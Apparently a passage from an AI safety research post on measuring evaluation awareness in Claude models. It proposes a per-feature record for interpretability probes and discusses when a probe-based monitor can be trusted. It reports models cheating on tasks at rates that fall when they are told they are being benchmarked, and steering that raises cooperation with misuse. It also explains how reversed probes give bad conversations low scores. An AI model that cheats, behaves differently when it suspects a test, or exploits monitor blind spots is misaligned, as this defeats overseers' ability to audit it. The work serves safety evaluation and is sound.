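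The method of measurement had changed by the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the new method, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

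This is a richer measure than a probe score, but it leaves out the sign, so a transcript can score 7 whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. The post criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Readers who want to discount the audit results need both.

A simple prompt can provide a test in the other direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of telling models that their environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. In a task with an obvious chance to cheat, this cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it tests only one added line, chosen as the most "telling" of the prompt changes in an earlier post. Still, it suggests that awareness reduces cheating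 in Fable 5.2, and that a sign measured on one version may be a poor guide to the size of the effect on the next. Running such prompts alongside steering in both directions would take little effort, and agreement between them would be much better evidence than either gives alone.

### A record for each feature

A feature that supports a safety claim should come with a short record of what people have tested. The table gives one for the evaluation-awareness vectors in Mythos Preview.

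| Entry | Evaluation-awareness vectors |
|---|---|
| How it was made | Differences between activations on matched prompts |
| Other meanings that fit the same data | Suspicion of the user, or general caution |
| Model version and place | An early version of Mythos Preview, at all layers |
| Reading sign, by context | No AUROC given; a related probe was noisy |
| Effect of subtracting | Fewer mentions of tests and more cooperation with misuse |
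| Effect of adding | None reported |
| Controls | Unrelated sentence pairs, with smaller or non-significant effects |
| Individual inputs | Averages only |
| Next test due | Both directions, on the final version |

For a monitor, the record should also give the threshold, the token where the probe is read, and the catch and false-alarm rates in the worst context tested. Empty entries are useful because they show which claims the feature cannot support. Here, they rule out any claim about the effect of adding the vectors.

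How complete the record must be depends on the use, and an alarm needs the least complete one. A developer can switch on an alarm once the frozen probe ranks known bad cases above harmless ones in the contexts where it will run, provided that it only adds to other monitors and a low score never cancels their alarms. A reversal in an untested context then wastes reviewers' time and misses cases, but the other monitors still work. Reviewers should also read a sample of the lowest-scoring conversations every week or so, because a reversed probe gives bad conversations low scores.

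A low score should count as reassurance only if known bad cases from the same model, in the same kind of context, have scored high. This holds even if the probe has an excellent AUROC elsewhere. Without this rule, the Bird Labs organism would have passed on the free tier.

An intervention needs evidence from the model's behaviour in the setting where it will run. The developer should steer in both directions with controls, read what replaces the unwanted behaviour, and set a limit on how many inputs may show a change in the wrong direction. After release, the developer has to check that the intervention still works by using the model's text or an independent monitor, because a probe that uses the steering direction would indicate success even if the behaviour had reversed.
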